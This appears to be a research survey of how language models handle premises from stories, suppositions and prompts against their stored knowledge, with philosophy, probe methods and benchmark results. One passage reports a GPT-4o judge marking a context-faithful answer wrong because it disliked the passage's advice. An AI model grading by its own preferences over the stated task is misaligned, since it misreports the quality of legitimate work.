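# Truth in context and truth in the world: how language models represent what holds in a story, a hypothetical or a supplied premise

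## Truth in a story, under a supposition and in the world

"Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is true in Arthur Conan Doyle's stories and false in the history of London. Whether a speaker should call it true depends on who is asking. *Telling the Tale* (2020), an article on the philosophy of fiction, gives two examples. In a general knowledge test, "true" is the correct answer, but a naive tourist who asks near Baker Street station should be told that Holmes was a fictional character.

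Language models, the programs behind chatbots, also have to keep track of both what holds in a text and what holds in reality. A language model is trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and from this it stores knowledge that it can recall without help from the user, such as that Paris is in France. The user then writes a prompt, which may contain a chapter of a novel, a thought experiment or a mistake. A statement is true in context if it holds given the prompt, and true in the world if it holds in reality, whatever the prompt contains. When a premise in the prompt (a supplied premise) leads to one answer and stored knowledge leads to another, the model faces a knowledge conflict between the supplied answer and the stored answer.

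A novelist who asks a model about her own plot wants answers that are true in the story, but when she asks it a geography question, she wants answers that are true in the world. From the numbers inside a model, researchers can compute a score that tracks whether a statement is true, and some hope to use such scores to check the model's honesty. The distinction matters here too, because the check is of little use if the score only follows whatever the prompt last supposed.

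A frame is the wording around a premise that shows how the writer means it. A fiction frame puts the premise inside a story ("In this novel, Paris is an Italian city"). With a supposition frame, the writer asks the reader to entertain the premise ("Suppose Paris were in Italy"). In a bare assertion, the premise stands alone ("Paris is in Italy"). Philosophers studied fiction and supposition long before language models existed, and much of their work concerns which real facts also hold within the frame.

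### Which facts enter a story

David Lewis's *Truth in fiction* (1978) treats "Holmes lived in Baker Street" as short for "In the Holmes stories, Holmes lived in Baker Street", which is true without qualification. The text alone doesn't determine which sentences with that prefix are true. Conan Doyle never mentions Holmes's liver, yet he has one in the stories. Nor can a reader simply add every real fact to the text, because in reality no detective named Holmes ever lived at 221B.

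Lewis's solution uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. It considers the worlds where someone tells the story as known fact rather than as fiction. "In fiction F, φ" is true if some such world where φ holds differs less from our world, on balance, than any such world where φ fails. So it is true in the stories that Holmes has a liver, because a Holmes without one would be a needless departure from reality. The analysis leaves open whether his liver is of average size.

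This makes too much true in a story. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019), if Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs at the battle of Austerlitz, then that is true in the Holmes stories too. In a worse case, "The Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a snake climbed down a bell-rope to kill its victim. Conan Doyle probably had a Russell's viper in mind, and Russell's vipers cannot climb ropes. It would follow that Holmes bungled the case, but readers don't think he did.

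Lewis therefore offered another version, which starts from what the story's original community openly believed instead of from the actual world. This avoids the earlier problems, since nobody had a belief about Napoleon's exact hair count and Conan Doyle's readers accepted that the snake could climb. But it has problems of its own. Badura and Berto's *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision* (2018) describes an anti-Nazi novelist writing in Nazi Germany. On Lewis's second analysis, the regime's beliefs about Jews are true in the novel even though its author rejects them.

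The philosopher Kendall Walton arrived at a similar pair of principles by another route and decided that they were only rules of thumb. Some of what readers take to be true in a story comes from other stories rather than from reality. Zombies stumble because they stumble in other zombie stories. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, accepted that a dragon breathes fire even if its own tale does not mention it, because the audience pools what it pretends to learn from many tales. Lewis also considered stories that contradict themselves, such as the Sherlock Holmes stories, which put Watson's single war wound in his shoulder in one place and in his leg in another. Lewis came to prefer the view that each claim is true in the stories but their conjunction is not, so a reader cannot freely combine claims from the text. A long prompt that contradicts itself poses the same difficulty.

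In work on language models, *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) uses Lewis's notion of truth in a fiction to define a plot hole. It counts a proposition in a story as a continuity error if the rest of the story implies its negation. The paper widens this definition to include readers' background beliefs, since many plot holes only show up against common knowledge. Experimenters who build a test must label each statement as true or false in context, and the label is firm only where the philosophers' rival accounts agree. They agree that Holmes has a liver but not on whether he is a poor judge of snakes, so only the first statement is a safe test item.

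### Which facts survive a supposition

Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, gave a way to evaluate counterfactuals, which are "if" sentences contrary to fact. A person hypothetically adds the "if" clause to their beliefs, keeps it fixed while adjusting the others as far as consistency requires, and then checks whether the main clause is true. Beliefs that are independent of the supposition stay the same, because "the rational man does not change his beliefs without reason".

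Stalnaker turned this method for deciding what to believe into a condition for truth. Let f be a function that takes a supposition A and a world α and returns the world where A is true that otherwise differs least from α. Then "if A, then B" is true in α exactly when B is true in f(A, α). Lewis's theory, in *Counterfactuals* (1973), is similar but does not require a single nearest world. His example was "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". This is true, roughly, if kangaroos topple over in every situation where they have no tails and that is otherwise as much like ours as the missing tails allow.

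If Paris were in Italy, a premise that researchers have since given to language models, the Eiffel Tower would be in Italy too, because the supposition leaves the tower in Paris. The supposition does not require any change to nineteenth-century history, and the principle of minimal change counts against making one. This answers the objection that an Italian Paris would never have held the 1889 exhibition for which Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower.

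The premise that Paris is in Italy does not specify whether the city or the border has moved. If Italy has expanded to include Paris, it probably also includes Lyon, which lies between Turin and Paris. Bordeaux, far to the southwest, can stay French either way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactuals, W. V. Quine raised the same worry by asking whether, if Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian or Verdi French. Quine thought no state of the world could settle the question. Lewis concluded that the context of the conversation helps settle it. A careful test of a model therefore asks about the Eiffel Tower and Bordeaux but not Lyon.

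Minimal change has proved hard to define. Lewis first relied on our ordinary sense of overall similarity. Pavel Tichý objected with the example of a man named Jones, who always wears a hat in the rain and wears it at random on dry days. It is raining, and Jones has the hat on. Overall similarity suggests that he would still be wearing it if the day had been dry, because that preserves the fact that he has it on, but the right answer is that there is no telling. In 1979 Lewis replied by ranking the differences that count against similarity. Large violations of natural law count most, then any shortening of the stretch of history that matches ours exactly, then small violations of law. Resemblance in particular facts after that stretch counts for little or nothing.

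That works for the hat but fails for a coin. You decline to bet on heads, and the coin lands heads. "If you had bet heads, you would have won" sounds true, and it holds fixed how the coin landed, even though the coin landed after the change. Later theorists explain the difference by dependence, since the hat depended on the rain but the coin did not depend on the bet. On this view, a premise changes whatever depends on it and leaves everything else fixed.

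Adding to a supposition can reverse its consequences. If you had struck the match, it would have lit, but if you had struck it in a room without oxygen, it would not have. This matters for long prompts because each new premise may undo an earlier inference. A reader therefore cannot just store the consequences of the first premise and add to them.

### When the premise is just there

Lewis's storyteller pretends to relate known fact, but someone who writes "Paris is in Italy" without presenting it as fiction or supposition seems to mean it, and the reader has to decide whether to believe it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, distinguish two policies a model can follow when a prompt contains such a premise. It can assume that whatever the prompt asserts is true, or it can ignore whether the prompt affirms or denies the premise and rely on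 its own degree of belief in it. They write P(H) for the degree of belief in a statement H without a premise and P(H|Q) for the degree of belief in H after a premise Q.

Whether a model should rely on the prompt or on its stored knowledge depends on the case. If the prompt states that a restaurant moved last week, the model should accept this, because its stored knowledge may be out of date. It should not accept a statement that Paris is in Italy unless the user evidently wants to pretend. A model that still places the Eiffel Tower in France after such a statement may therefore have rejected a false claim, but the same answer is an error if the prompt asks the model to suppose that Paris is in Italy.

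### Four things a competent reader does

Where the frame is clearly fiction or supposition, the accounts above give a fairly definite picture of competent reading.

1. The reader accepts the premise. Stalnaker's recipe begins with it and protects it from later adjustment. For fiction, Badura and Berto adopt the matching default that whatever a reliable narrator states explicitly is true in the story.
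2. The reader keeps every real fact the premise does not disturb. Bordeaux stays in France, and the Eiffel Tower stays in Paris and so travels with it.
3. The reader answers questions about reality from reality. The prefix "in the story" covers only what stands behind it, and Stalnaker's added belief is hypothetical from the start. Someone who breaks into the thought experiment with "but where is Paris really?" should hear "France".
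4. The reader drops the premise when the frame ends.

Two of these are not clear-cut even for people. Fiction can teach real facts. Lewis's postscripts give the example of an insider's political exposé with characters called "Nicksen" and "Hague", from which an informed audience could learn what happened in Washington. Someone answering from reality can still learn from a story, but they need some reason to think that the author kept to the truth on the point.

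A premise that has been dropped can also still affect which possibilities speakers take seriously in the next supposition. Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies noticed that "If I had shirked my duty, no harm would have ensued" sounds fine at first, but sounds wrong after somebody has remarked that harm would have ensued if you had shirked yours too. The earlier supposition doesn't change anybody's view of who actually did their duty, which is what the fourth requirement protects.

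### What researchers can see and change inside a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. The model cuts the text into words or pieces of words and gives each position in the text a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. It processes these vectors in a series of layers, a few dozen in most models. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. The running vector at a position is the residual stream, and the numbers a model computes along the way are its activations. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next word.

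Attention heads move information between positions, while the rest of a layer works on each position separately. A head at the current position gives a weight to every earlier position and copies a transformed version of the information there, mostly from the positions with high weight. Take the prompt "Suppose Paris were in Italy. The Eiffel Tower is in". At the last word, one head, called a context head, might attend to "Italy" and push the model towards that answer. Another, called a memory head, might attend to "Eiffel Tower", where earlier layers have already retrieved the usual facts, and push the model towards "France".

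This design has no mechanism for deleting a premise, so later positions can attend to it as long as it is still in the text, even after the words "back to reality". To stop using the premise, a model must give it less weight or counteract what it contributes.

A truth probe is a simple classifier that tries to tell true from false statements by the activations alone. The easiest kind to understand uses a difference of means. Run the model on many statements whose truth is known, and record the activation vector **x** for each, at a chosen layer and position. Average the vectors of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

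θ = mean(**x** | true) − mean(**x** | false)

The vector θ points along the truth direction. The truth reading for a new statement is p(**x**) = σ(θ·**x**), where θ·**x** is the sum of the products of matching entries and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers normally subtract an overall average from every vector first. Suppose each statement is represented by two numbers, and the true statements average (3, 1) while the false ones average (1, 1). Their difference is θ = (2, 0) and their midpoint is (2, 1). For a new statement at (2.5, 4), subtracting the midpoint gives (0.5, 3), whose product with θ is 1, so the truth reading is about 0.73.

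Logistic regression is another way to find a direction, by fitting one to the labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses no labels. It looks for a direction along which the readings for a statement and its negation add up to one, and it penalizes readings of one half for both. With any method, a truth reading may differ from what the model believes. Schouten and colleagues review work in which probes failed on negated sentences. They also discuss critics who point out that a probe might pick up how commonly people hold a belief, or what some person in the text would think, if either happens to correlate with truth in the training examples.

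A probe also cannot show that the model uses the information the probe detects. To test that, researchers change the model's activations and observe the effect on its output. In patching, they replace activations in one run with those from another. For example, they might run the model on "Suppose Paris were in Spain. The Eiffel Tower is in", but replace the output of one attention head with its output from a run with "Italy" in place of "Spain". If the model now completes the sentence with "Italy", that head's output carried information from the premise. Steering is cruder and needs no second run. Researchers add a multiple of some vector, such as θ, to the residual stream while the model runs, and observe how its answers change. Schouten and colleagues summarise earlier work in which shifting activations along truth directions reduced false answers in one case and led a model to label false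 statements as true in another.

### The two-by-two test

Under "Suppose Paris were in Italy", every statement has a truth value in context and another in the world, which makes four cells.

| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| True in context | Bordeaux is in France | The Eiffel Tower is in Italy |
| False in context | The Eiffel Tower is in France | Bordeaux is in Italy |

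The two Bordeaux statements are the matched cells, where truth in context and truth in the world coincide. They test whether a model keeps the facts that the context leaves unchanged, since a model that treats all of France as part of Italy gets them wrong. Because the two kinds of truth coincide there, these statements cannot show which kind a probe has found.

Let c be +1 for a statement that is true in context and −1 for one that is false in context, and let w do the same for the world. Suppose that a truth reading, before any squeezing, is a mixture r = a·c + b·w. On the Bordeaux statements c equals w, so the readings are a + b for the true statement and −(a + b) for the false one. A pure context reading (a = 1, b = 0), a pure world reading (a = 0, b = 1) and an even blend (a = b = ½) therefore all give +1 and −1. On the Eiffel Tower statements the readings are a − b for Italy and b −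 a for France, so the context reading gives +1 and −1, the world reading gives −1 and +1, and the blend gives 0 for both.

Researchers usually report how well a probe sorts true statements from false ones as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly drawn true statement gets a higher reading than a randomly drawn false one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 is perfect sorting, 0.5 is what guessing gives, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. The scores for the four Paris statements follow.

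| Reading | All four cells, against the world | All four cells, against the context | Mixed cells, against the world | Mixed cells, against the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure context | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pure world | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Even blend | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The blend is at chance on the mixed cells, yet it scores 0.875 on both questions when the results are pooled over all four cells. The pooled score makes it look like a probe that tracks both reality and the story fairly well, but all of its apparent skill comes from Bordeaux.

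A model that represents the two kinds of truth separately has at least two directions in its activations, one whose reading tracks c and another whose reading tracks w. A single entangled direction cannot do this, because it gives each statement only one reading. If that reading ranks the Eiffel Tower in Italy above or below the Eiffel Tower in France, the order is right for one kind of truth and wrong for the other, and a tie is right for neither. Reversing the sign of the reading does not help, because it corrects the order for the Eiffel Tower but makes the order for Bordeaux wrong.

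The mixed cells are not enough by themselves, though, because in them c is always the opposite of w. A probe trained only on such statements to detect truth in context could equally have learned to detect falsehood in the world. Ruling that out requires including the matched cells in training. A probe may also respond to the clash between c and w, which is present in both mixed cells and absent from both matched ones. Such a probe will respond to the Eiffel Tower statement whichever country the statement names.

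## Answering under a counterfactual premise: vegetarian cats and Paris in Italy

The simplest way to study how a model treats a false premise is to supply one, ask a question that depends on it and look at the answer. This does not show what happens inside the model, but it does show which of a competent reader's habits its output reflects. The early tests only compared the probabilities that a model gave to two possible next words.

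### Vegetarian cats

Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, took their sentences from experiments on human readers. In the counterfactual-world condition, the model reads "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with", and the right continuation is "cabbages" rather than "fish". In the real-world condition, the first sentence becomes "Because cats are carnivores, people love them", and "fish" is right. A third condition drops the first sentence to measure which word is more probable without a premise. Li and colleagues counted how often the model gave the counterfactual word, here "cabbages", the higher probability.

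They used 128 items from the human experiments and generated 10,720 more. Of the five models they tested, GPT-2 and GPT-3 continue a text, while BERT, RoBERTa and MPNet fill in a missing word. The table shows the percentage of generated items in which a model gave "cabbages" a higher probability than "fish". A model that answers correctly should have a high percentage in the first column and low percentages in the others.

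| Model | If cats were vegetarians | Because cats are carnivores | No premise | If cats were vegetarians … In reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 53.7 | 29.5 | 31.5 | 51.9 |
| GPT-3 | 71.3 | 2.5 | 14.7 | 28.0 |
| BERT | 34.2 | 14.3 | 35.2 | 39.4 |
| RoBERTa | 61.4 | 26.5 | 47.2 | 57.3 |
| MPNet | 66.9 | 15.6 | 36.6 | 58.1 |

Every model preferred "cabbages" more often after the vegetarian sentence than after the carnivore one, but for most the effect was small. GPT-2 chose "cabbages" about half the time under the vegetarian premise, and BERT chose it slightly less often under that premise than with no premise. GPT-3 did best, and it also had the strongest knowledge of what cats really eat. Li and colleagues report that in all five models, the preference for the counterfactual word was stronger on items where the model knew the real fact better. They suggest this may be because a fact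 that appears often in training probably also appears often in suppositions about what would happen if it were false.

A model can pass this test without understanding suppositions, just by making "cabbages" more likely whenever "vegetarians" is nearby. So Li and colleagues kept the first sentence and began the second with "In reality", which makes "fish" the right word again (the last column). Four of the five models changed little or, like BERT, moved slightly in the wrong direction. GPT-3's preference for the word that fits the supposition fell from 71.3% to 28.0%, but that is still about twice its rate with no premise, so the supposition still affected the answer after the text had returned to reality. On the 128 original items, GPT-3 fell only from 68.8% to 56.2%. Li and colleagues suspect that the drop was bigger on the generated items partly because the trigger word is further from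 the answer in them.

Another test removed stored knowledge as well by replacing "cats" with "the pets", whose diet nobody can know in advance. After "If the pets were vegetarians, people would love them", a sentence beginning "In fact" should end in "fish", because "if … were" implies that the pets are not vegetarians. After "Because the pets are vegetarians", it should end in "cabbages". Both versions contain the word "vegetarians", so they can be told apart only by their grammar. On the generated items, GPT-3 preferred "fish" 47.6% of the time in the first case and 32.2% in the second. The gap was under ten points for each of the other four models and zero for one of them, BERT. With no first sentence, GPT-3 chose "fish" in 73.8% of items, so mentioning vegetarians at all changed its answers more than the grammar did.

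The percentages come from models that are long out of date and don't describe any in use today. The controls are still more useful, especially the no-premise baseline and the "In reality" sentence. One gap in the design is that no item asks about something the premise doesn't affect, such as what dogs eat, so a model that applied vegetarianism to every animal would have scored just as well.

### Paris in Italy and rain in the desert

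Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, use the question "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" to separate two demands. The model has to suspend the stored fact that Paris is in France, which they call contextual override, while still using the stored fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, which they call selective retrieval. A model that relies only on its memory answers "France", and one that relies only on the prompt is missing the fact that the tower is in Paris.

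*Better Think Thrice* (2026) similarly divides the task into recognizing that the question concerns a changed world and working out what follows there. It also offers an explanation for failures, drawn from causal inference. Data record the outcome under the condition that actually held but not the outcome that would have occurred under an alternative, so a model trained on them learns only what actually happened. This can't be the whole explanation, because models also learn from novels, thought experiments and arguments about what might have been.

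For their main experiments, Yamin and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about causes instead of questions about Paris. They assumed that a model has stored chains such as "rain causes flooding, which causes damage", then supplied one causal premise and asked about a consequence one or two steps further on. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model GPT-5, and guessing would score 50%.

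| The premise … | Example premise | Example question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| agrees with stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain cause infrastructure damage? | 90 to 100% |
| adds to it | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60 to 75% |
| contradicts it | Excessive rain causes desert expansion | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | near 50% |
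| has nothing to do with the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | high, nearly 100% for GPT-5 |

Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step did not solve the problem. Yamin and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on 160 worked examples. This raised accuracy to about 90% when the premise added something new, but helped only slightly when the premise contradicted stored knowledge. They conclude that the models have difficulty overriding stored knowledge, and suspect that developers' training for factual accuracy makes this worse.

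### What the prompts asked

The prompts in the paper's appendix ask the models to assume the premise. Without that instruction, the correct answer to whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth would be "no", and the models' low scores would show only that they answered about the real world. The direct prompt opens with "Assume that", states the premise, and continues "Given this statement, does" one event "logically cause" the other, which ties the question to the premise. The step-by-step prompt keeps "Assume that" but leaves out "Given this statement", so the model has to infer that the assumption still applies, as a competent reader would.

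A careful reader could still answer "no" to the cactus question while accepting the premise. The statement that rain expands deserts does not logically imply anything about cacti unless the reader adds the fact that cacti grow in deserts. The prompt's last line, "Feel free to extrapolate beyond the given context", permits this, but it also permits the reader to use everything else they know about rain. Under Stalnaker's recipe, a reader who supposes that heavy rain spreads deserts can still believe that too much water rots a cactus. Rain then gives cacti more land and also kills them on it. The expected answer considers only the first effect.

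The answer key has another weakness, because a language model wrote the chains of events. For the contradictory premises, it was told to produce an effect that is the opposite of what it should be, with "Cancer -> Longer Life" as an example. It is unclear what else would be true in a world where cancer lengthens life. A score near 50% is also hard to interpret, because a model could get it by guessing randomly or, if the key contains equal numbers of each answer, by answering "no" every time.

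The jump to about 90% after fine-tuning on 160 examples looks more like learning which reading the examiners want than gaining a new ability. But if misreading the questions were the only problem in the contradictory cases, the same training should have fixed those too. So the finding probably reflects some real difficulty, though these scores don't show how much. Yamin and colleagues give no human scores on the same questions, which would have helped show whether the task is hard or the answer key is doubtful.

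### Small transformers trained from scratch

Yamin and colleagues ran a second set of experiments that avoids these disputes over wording by using no English. They generated a random network of entities joined by relations and gave every entity and relation its own symbol. A single link is an atomic fact, like "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Two links in a row give an inferred fact, like "the Eiffel Tower is in France", with Paris as the bridge between them. They trained small transformers on all the atomic facts and some of the inferred ones until the models could also work out inferred facts they had never seen.

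The next step was fine-tuning on counterfactual questions. Each prompt contained one false link, then a question that required two links. The prompts were divided into three equal groups, which Yamin and colleagues illustrate with places.

- At hop one, the premise changes the first link: "If Paris was in Spain, what language would be spoken in Paris?" The model must take Spain from the prompt and the language of Spain from memory.
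- At hop two, the premise changes the second link, as in the question about the Eiffel Tower and Italy. The model must first recall that the tower is in Paris, because only then does it become clear that the premise matters.
- An irrelevant premise changes nothing. The example moves New York to Canada and then asks which country the Eiffel Tower is in.

Early in fine-tuning, the models learned to repeat the entity named in the premise. This is always correct at hop two, so accuracy there rose sharply, then fell as training continued. The models never did well on irrelevant premises, although these made up a third of the training examples. They could combine a supplied link with a stored one, but they did not learn to tell when the supplied link was relevant to the question.

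To check whether further training erases old knowledge, Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of model to write out both steps of an ordinary two-link question, with no false premise. The model reached 100% accuracy, so forgetting in general does not explain the failure. In another run, they mixed the counterfactual questions into the original training instead of adding them afterwards. Accuracy then approached 100% even in the worst of the three groups, and the models got there faster when a special symbol marked the counterfactual examples. The symbol acts as a frame. The result also fits the argument about factual training data in *Better Think Thrice*, since the models learned to handle suppositions when their original training included them.

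This result shows that the Paris question is not enough on its own to test reasoning, because a model that copies the last country in the prompt also answers "Italy". Only the New York version, or a question about Bordeaux, distinguishes copying from reasoning.

The small models erred by following the premise too much, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-5 erred by falling back on stored knowledge. Yamin and colleagues attributed the difference to post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Later evidence for that explanation is mixed. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) compared open models before and after post-training on simple factual conflicts. Post-training made stored answers less common in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, by 12.7 percentage points on average, but more common in the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral's Ministral-3, by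 20.9 points.

### What-if questions in 2026

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, tested newer models on longer, more open-ended problems. Their benchmark has 220 questions, such as "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?", from sites including *xkcd*'s "What If" and alternate-history forums. No single answer is correct, so they graded the reasoning. Another model, GPT-5.4, broke each answer into a chart of causal claims and checked whether the answer's own text supported each link. It also graded the answer against a list of criteria for that question, including faithfulness to the premise. The final score is the average of the two grades.

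GPT-5.5 came first with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 56.3. The lowest of the six models scored 52.0. Wang and colleagues list "premise drift" among the persistent faults, meaning that answers depart from the supposition, for instance by reverting to how things really are. The totals do not measure premise drift directly because they also reflect missing mechanisms and unsupported links, so a model could keep to the premise of a world without smartphones throughout and still lose a third of its marks.

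Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found that a model that grades answers can also slip from truth in context to truth in the world. In one case, a passage recommended treating toothache with sandpaper, honey with vinegar and a few drops of motor oil. A model was asked whether one can treat a toothache at home, and the expected answer was "yes". The model answered in line with the passage, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.90 between the humans. The what-if benchmark instructs its judge to reward faithfulness to the premise, which should help, but the judge might still mark down a faithful answer about a strange world.

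### When the supplied answer wins

Much of the research on knowledge conflicts uses a simpler task than the Eiffel Tower question. The prompt contains a false answer and asks for exactly that fact, so the model needs no further inference. Even so, the older studies seem to contradict each other. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) compares a 2021 study in which models kept the stored answer about 47% of the time with a 2023 study in which they followed the context about 96% of the time.

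The first figure, 47%, does not appear in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). In that paper, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues trained the model T5 to answer questions from a passage, then replaced the answer in the passage with another name. One altered passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. Asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany". Models trained on one question set gave the stored answer in up to 20% of cases, and models trained on another did so in up to 75%. They also measured a memorization ratio, the share of stored answers among all cases where the model gave either the stored or the supplied answer. On questions like those in training, this ratio rose from under 15% in the smallest model to at least 50% in the largest.

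The 96% matches ChatGPT's result in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Given two passages that contradicted its stored answer and none that supported it, ChatGPT had a memorization ratio, the rate at which a model keeps its stored answer, of 3.7%, compared with 8.9% for GPT-4. The spread between models was much wider on a set of true-or-false reasoning questions, where the small open model Vicuna-7B kept its stored answer 44.9% of the time.

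Jeripity Venkata argues that the studies disagree because they put models in different situations. Whether a model follows a document depends on the document's quality when it is the only source, and on the strength of the model's memory when the document competes with the model's own answer. An instruction that names the source to use can override both factors.

The case that the quality of evidence matters rests mainly on Xie and colleagues, who tried both kinds of passage on the same models. First they swapped names, as Longpre and colleagues had, to produce text like "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." Then they had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting the false answer, for example one that makes Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites an official website. With these passages, the models mostly gave the false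 answer. Fouilhé and colleagues compared a bare false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words). The passage raised the share of supplied answers in all 31 open models they tested, by 19 points in the median model.

Training also affects how much a model relies on the passage. Longpre and colleagues trained their models on passages from an imperfect search system, and the worse the search, the more the models ignored the passage. In effect, they learned that passages are unreliable. When the training mix included passages with swapped names, the ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Without those passages, it was already only 1.5% on new questions whose answers never occurred in training. Much of the models' well-known tendency to stick to memorized answers therefore involved answers they had recently been trained on.

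The number of sources also has a strong effect. When Xie and colleagues gave models one passage for each side, ChatGPT kept its stored answer 43% of the time and GPT-4 65%. With two passages for the stored answer and one against, the rates were 86% and 91%. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, tested models that read many passages at once. Some memorization, 2 to 15%, remained even when they altered every passage, and the models leaned towards the original answer when they altered only some. Repetition has an effect even though it adds no evidence. When Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the false sentence once, the share of supplied answers rose to between 85 and 97% in every Pythia model. Order also matters, and its effect differs by model. With one passage on each side, Llama 2 7B kept its stored answer 33% of the time if the supporting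 passage came first and 83% if it came last.

To measure strength of memory, Jeripity Venkata sorted 450 questions, mostly about films and books, by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. In the first version, a bare assertion, the prompt stated a false answer ("The director of Supercock is David Nutter") and then asked the question. In the second, the model answered from memory and was then shown the false sentence, introduced as a new, conflicting source. Two further versions, run on 100 of the questions, told the model to use only the document or only its own knowledge. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence.

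| Model | False sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use the document | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

The first column counts against any view that a false premise has to be well argued. One unsupported sentence was enough, and for GPT-5.5 it worked as well on the most viewed subjects as on obscure ones. By default these models come close to the policy of treating whatever the prompt asserts as true. That is less foolish than it sounds. With no document at all, the models answered only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly, so for many items they had no true answer to defend. Familiarity made a difference once the model had committed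 itself. GPT-5.5 then switched to the false answer on 94.6% of the obscure subjects and 71.0% of the well-known ones. (The paper's discussion attaches the 94.6% to well-known facts, but its results table does not.)

Fouilhé and colleagues only partly confirm the effect of familiarity. They gave their models prompts like "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Of the 31 models, 17 gave their stored answers clearly more often for frequently mentioned countries, but the effect disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models. Larger models kept their stored answers more often overall. Some small models that seemed to follow the context faithfully had no stored answer that could conflict with it. When asked who wrote a book, several of them recalled nothing even without a conflicting premise.

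The largest effect is in the last two columns of the table, where an instruction moved GPT-5.5 from 100% to 6% on the same questions with the same false sentence in the prompt. So the newer commercial models can set aside either a stored fact or a supplied one when the prompt makes clear which one to use. This makes it less likely that the near-chance scores on the desert questions come from an inability to accept a false premise, and more likely that the models have trouble working out what follows from it.

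Results from Sun and colleagues are a reason not to generalize too far from the 100%. They too told models to rely only on the passage, but their questions required paraphrase or inference, not just copying a name. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage was absurd (one attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a witch's dance party) than when it agreed with the model's stored knowledge. When the task was only to copy out a sentence, conflict made little difference. When told to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with a plausible contradiction. The 33.7% may overstate the failures, because the plausible contradictions came from datasets in which a question has more than one acceptable answer backed by real sources. A model that changes its answer after reading such a passage may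 have learned something, though the scoring counts the new answer as wrong.

Phrasing can change a model's answer even when it contains no instruction. After the false sentence about a capital, Qwen3-14B never gave the stored answer in the question-and-answer format. When the prompt instead continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the model gave the stored answer 95% of the time. "Of course" perhaps signals common knowledge, but it is not an instruction to disregard the previous sentence. An experiment with a single template could therefore suggest that the model always follows the premise or almost always ignores it. Fouilhé and colleagues also converted the residual stream at each layer into word probabilities, and found that the supplied and stored answers separate decisively only in the second half of the network.

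## Attention heads that carry the supplied answer and the stored one

The supplied and stored answers diverge in the second half of the network, where attention heads bring information to the last word of the prompt. Since 2023, several groups have looked for the heads that promote each answer and tried to change the model's choice by strengthening or weakening them. They succeeded often enough that "memory head" and "context head" became common terms. Later experiments showed that a head can meet the criteria for a memory head without recalling anything.

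### One prompt, position by position

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The stored answer is "Apple" and the supplied answer is "Google". The model has 12 layers of 12 heads each. They took the facts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs true statements with false alternatives, and kept only those the model completes correctly without the false sentence. The model continued with the supplied word 96% of the time.

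They used the logit lens to follow the two answers through the network. A model's final step gives every word in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. The logit lens applies that step early, to the residual stream at any layer and position, and measures how highly a word already scores there.

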